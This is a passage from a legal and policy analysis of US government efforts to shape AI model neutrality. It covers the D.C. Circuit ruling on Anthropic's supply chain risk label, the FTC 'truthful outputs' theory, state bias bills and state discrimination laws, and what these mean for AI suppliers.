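On 25 September 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the parallel designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk under a broader 2018 law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the opinion at length, the majority agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing "a contract term that the Department deemed essential". The majority also held that a company can be a supply chain risk without any bad motive.

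The two decisions concern different laws, and the appeals court wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the law she applied. But the judges disagree about why the government acted, and a retaliation claim depends on that motive. Lin's account fits the record better in one respect, because a disagreement over a contract term doesn't by itself explain a ban on Anthropic at non-military agencies. The appeals court, however, was reviewing only the Pentagon's narrower exclusion of Claude from its own supply chain.

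On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. On 20 November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to the rehearing, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The September decision stands until the court agrees to rehear the case.

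### What suppliers can infer

A supplier that refused a neutrality term might be told, as Anthropic was in Washington, that the government had excluded it for rejecting the term and not for its opinions. The supplier would have a better reply than Anthropic did, because a neutrality term regulates what the model says, while the term Anthropic rejected concerned what the customer could do with the model. A court would therefore have more reason to ask whether the neutrality term itself is constitutional.

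The appeals court's reasoning about training is also broad. When Anthropic argued that it has no remote "kill switch" for Claude, the judges answered that it still shapes the model's behaviour in each new version, which every developer does. The government has not used the 2018 law against a model's political lean, which doesn't obviously stop a product from working. But in the California case, officials wrote that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude to reflect "its moral and policy judgments". This is close to the order's concern about developers who encode ideological judgments.

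A supplier that refuses a contract term can now lose much more than the contract. Anthropic gave the California court unrebutted evidence that the sanctions would cut its revenue from defence-related customers by 50% to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Judge Karen Henderson warned in her dissent that any company replacing Anthropic would have to agree to Hegseth's demands or risk the same label. Other suppliers may therefore accept a vague neutrality clause that they could have challenged successfully in court.

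### How a purchasing rule can reach the public

The order gives agencies no power over the chatbot on a private citizen's phone. It can still affect that chatbot, because training a leading model is so expensive that suppliers often sell the same one to everyone. If a supplier changes the model's training to satisfy an agency, its other customers get the change too. Route Fifty's *Trump's order to remove 'woke' AI from government may have 'downstream impacts'* (2025) gives this reason for expecting the government's buying power to affect the whole industry.

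Some ways of complying would affect the public more than others. A system prompt or filter for federal users changes nothing for anyone else. Publishing a model card informs the public without altering the model. Retraining changes the answers everyone gets, unless the supplier maintains two versions.

Disclosure rules could also discourage companies from following other governments' laws. GSA's March draft would have made vendors disclose whether they had modified a model to comply with rules from anyone other than the US federal government, such as a state or the European Union. The draft did not ban such changes, but a vendor that had adjusted its model to meet a state's discrimination law would have had to report this to an administration that describes some of those laws as ideological. The easiest response would be to skip the adjustment or limit it to customers in that state.

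### Have consumer models changed because of the order?

There is no good evidence so far that the order has influenced AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic published their bias tests within four months of the order, which is consistent with it having prompted them. But Meta, Anthropic and Musk had all taken up the issue before the order, and all had conservative customers to please. The companies may even have influenced the government, since the bias test that OMB suggested resembles Anthropic's.

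Later tests also make a large effect unlikely. GPT-5.5 leaned left in The Washington Post's test nearly a year after the order, so any retraining OpenAI did to satisfy the order did not prevent that. No company document has come to light that gives the order as the reason for a change, and no supplier is known to have withdrawn a feature or policy when an agency objected. Either would be strong evidence of an effect. The Brennan Center's *How Trump's AI Policy Could Compromise the Technology* only predicted, in August 2025, that the order would promote censorship and make AI less reliable.

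### Missouri's inquiry into answers about Trump

Some officials have put pressure on the makers of consumer chatbots outside of government purchasing. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta hand over records of any effort to suppress information or curate answers. He suggested that the companies might be deceiving consumers, and objected that chatbots had ranked Trump worst when asked to rate the last five presidents on antisemitism. According to the account that prompted the inquiry, Microsoft's Copilot had declined to rank them.

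Consumer-protection law normally covers false or misleading claims that a company makes to its customers. A chatbot's ranking of presidents is an opinion, not a false claim about a product, so *Vullo* is a serious obstacle to an inquiry like Bailey's. In 2025, the D.C. Circuit also left in place an order blocking a Texas investigation of Media Matters, a liberal watchdog, because the state's attorney general had probably opened it in retaliation for the group's reporting.

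A state would have a better case if a company advertised its chatbot as neutral while secretly instructing it to favour one party. The state would then be enforcing the company's own promise, without having to decide what a neutral answer is. This gives developers a reason to be careful about claims like Meta's, which outsiders cannot check. Private lawsuits, such as Robby Starbuck's against Meta, put further pressure on developers.

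### "Truthful outputs" and the Federal Trade Commission

In his December 2025 order on state AI laws, Trump told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the national ban on deceptive business practices, to issue a policy statement within 90 days. The statement was to explain when that ban overrides state laws that require companies to alter the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The theory is that a state that requires a model to give less truthful answers is forcing its developer to deceive people, which federal law forbids.

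The theory would work best against a state that required a chatbot to misstate facts, but few if any states do. It is also legally weak because only Congress can give federal law priority over state law, and a policy statement is just an agency's reading of what Congress has already enacted. Courts would usually ask whether a company can comply with both federal and state law, and a developer can test its hiring software for discrimination without deceiving anyone, as long as it describes the software honestly.

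"Truthful" is also an odd description of many outputs that state laws cover. Suppose a hiring model gives applicants lower scores for gaps in employment, which hurts mothers who took time off. The score is a judgment about who would be a good employee, so a developer who removes the penalty has not turned a true statement into a false one. The administration's objection is stronger for predictions that someone can check. For example, if a lender adjusts accurate predictions of who will repay to make approval rates more equal, the predictions may become less accurate.

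### Bills on political bias

Legislators have also proposed rules for private models. Texas considered a ban on AI systems that intentionally discriminate by political viewpoint, but left it out of the AI law it passed in 2025. In a 2026 draft of a national AI bill, Senator Marsha Blackburn proposed independent audits of high-risk systems for bias, including bias based on political affiliation. She had earlier said that Google's Gemma generated a false sexual assault allegation against her.

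Neutrality rules for private models would be harder to defend than Executive Order 14319, because a legislature couldn't argue that it was only choosing what to buy. A ban on viewpoint discrimination would face a challenge under *Moody*. Requiring an audit is milder because it need not change a model's answers, but a government can't always force a company to report on a controversial subject. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social networks report how they handled hate speech and disinformation.

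### State duties to prevent discrimination

A supplier to federal agencies, or its customers, may also have to comply with state discrimination laws. Colorado's 2024 law, which Trump criticised in his December order, required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Illinois prohibits employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, and New York City requires annual bias audits of automated hiring tools. Texas has a narrower rule, under which unequal results alone don't prove an intent to discriminate.

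These duties conflict with the federal order less often than people claim. The state laws mostly cover decisions about jobs, loans and housing, while the order covers language models that federal agencies buy. Testing for discrimination doesn't breach the order, and the Energy Department's contract clause requires tests for demographic bias.

A conflict is more likely when a supplier acts on the results. If a company finds that its model summarises women's job applications less favourably than men's, it could retrain the model to treat matching applications alike. That should cause no conflict, because the order also counts discrimination by sex as a fault. But the company could instead adjust the model until it recommends men and women at equal rates, whatever their applications contain. This might protect an employer in Illinois, but a federal official could call it "manipulation of racial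 or sexual representation in model outputs".

The company could avoid most of the trouble by adjusting its hiring product instead of the underlying model. Large suppliers can afford to maintain separate products, but a small one that sells a single model to a state agency, a private employer and a federal department may have to give up one of those customers.
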